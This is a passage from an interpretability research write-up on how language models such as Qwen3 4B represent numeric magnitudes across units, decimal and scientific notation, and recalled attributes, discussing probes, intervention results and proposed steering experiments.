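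They compared this with swaps based on other variables. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the prediction on the same test cases for all four. The results are for metric lengths in Qwen3 4B, averaged over three layers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Variables that the intervention sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Overall size of each quantity | 80.8% |
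| Number difference and the size of each unit | 80.5% |
| Each number and each unit separately | 77.7% |

Setting the two differences controls the answer best, and Sasaki and colleagues found the same advantage in five other models. Random subspaces scored close to 50%, as did assigning each source prompt to the wrong subspace. But setting the overall sizes still scores 81%, so the model probably has some access to them.

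The experiment is also weaker evidence for separate number and unit codes than the table suggests. The best-performing variables compare the two quantities, whereas the overall sizes describe each quantity on its own. The model may have done much of the comparing by the end of the second quantity, which would favour differences of any kind. Among the variables that involve no comparison, overall sizes do slightly better than separate numbers and units. The errors in close comparisons are therefore better evidence than the interventions that the model treats numbers and units separately.

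These results apply to models that answer immediately. When Sasaki and colleagues let a version of Qwen3 4B write out its reasoning, the model often converted the units explicitly before answering.

### Decimals and scientific notation

The same number can also appear in different notations, such as 570 and 5.7 × 10². Yuchi and colleagues found that probes trained on one notation transferred poorly to the other, but a probe trained on both was typically off by only about 2.3%.

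The joint probe could do equally well if there were no common magnitude direction, so its performance doesn't show that it found one the other probes missed. In the following example, m is the logarithm of the number, and each probe uses the smallest weights that fit its training data.

| Arrangement | Decimal | Scientific | Decimal probe applied to scientific | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
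| No common direction | (0, m, 0) | (0, 0, m) | 0 | m |
| Partly common direction | (m, 2m, 0) | (m, 0, 2m) | m/5 | m |

In the first row, the two notations use perpendicular directions. The joint probe adds the second and third coordinates, so it succeeds on both notations even though they have no common direction. In the second row, the first coordinate holds the magnitude for both notations, but the decimal probe transfers badly because it also relies on the coordinate that only decimals use. Poor transfer therefore does not rule out a common direction.

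Models also do not necessarily use the magnitudes that a probe can read from their activations. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The models answered correctly in 50% to 70% of cases, although a probe could read the right answer from their activations in 94% to 99%. Training the models on the task raised their average accuracy to 91.6%, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 94.8%. Better internal comparisons may therefore improve the answers, but Yuchi and colleagues did not test this by steering the activations.

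*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) gives more support to a common code. It found that models represent numerals with similar wave patterns in different contexts, and that probes trained on some layers also work on others. However, such a code can identify a number without arranging numbers from small to large, so numerals could share it in every context and still have no common magnitude direction. For example, a wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value for 3, 13 and 23.

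### What carries over to remembered attributes

If models represent written quantities with different units or meanings along different directions, a single direction for all remembered attributes seems unlikely. The side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found could occur without a single direction. Their score measures only the order of the answers, so a small overlap between two directions could produce a high score if it shifted the answers slightly but consistently.

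The side effects could also come from a shared later computation. Even if the directions for birth year and population are perpendicular, the same later neurons could respond to both and help produce a larger or smaller number. Steering along either direction would then affect both answers, and removing any overlap between the directions would not stop the side effects. Freezing these neurons while steering, as in the experiment on comparing two numbers, could show whether this happens.

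Still, a numeral such as "1902" in the prompt gives the model the number directly, whereas at "Popper" the model has to retrieve the year from what it learned in training. A numeral also has only one value, while a town has an elevation, a population and a latitude, which the model may need to distinguish. The experiments on written quantities don't test how it does that. They also can't show whether a recalled elevation includes a unit, since a question like "How high is Sondrio?" contains no unit.

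Years may be a special case even when they appear in the prompt. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that models represent years much like other numbers in early layers, but increasingly organise them around a reference point in time in later layers. If recalled birth years follow the same pattern, how closely their representations resemble those of populations or elevations could depend on the layer.

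A direct test would fit a direction to written years and push activations along it at Popper's name. If the birth year in the answer rose and fell as predicted, more reliably than with random pushes, written and recalled years would share a usable direction. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may use different directions at numerals and at names but combine them later. Steering at several layers and at the tokens after the name would help to test for this.
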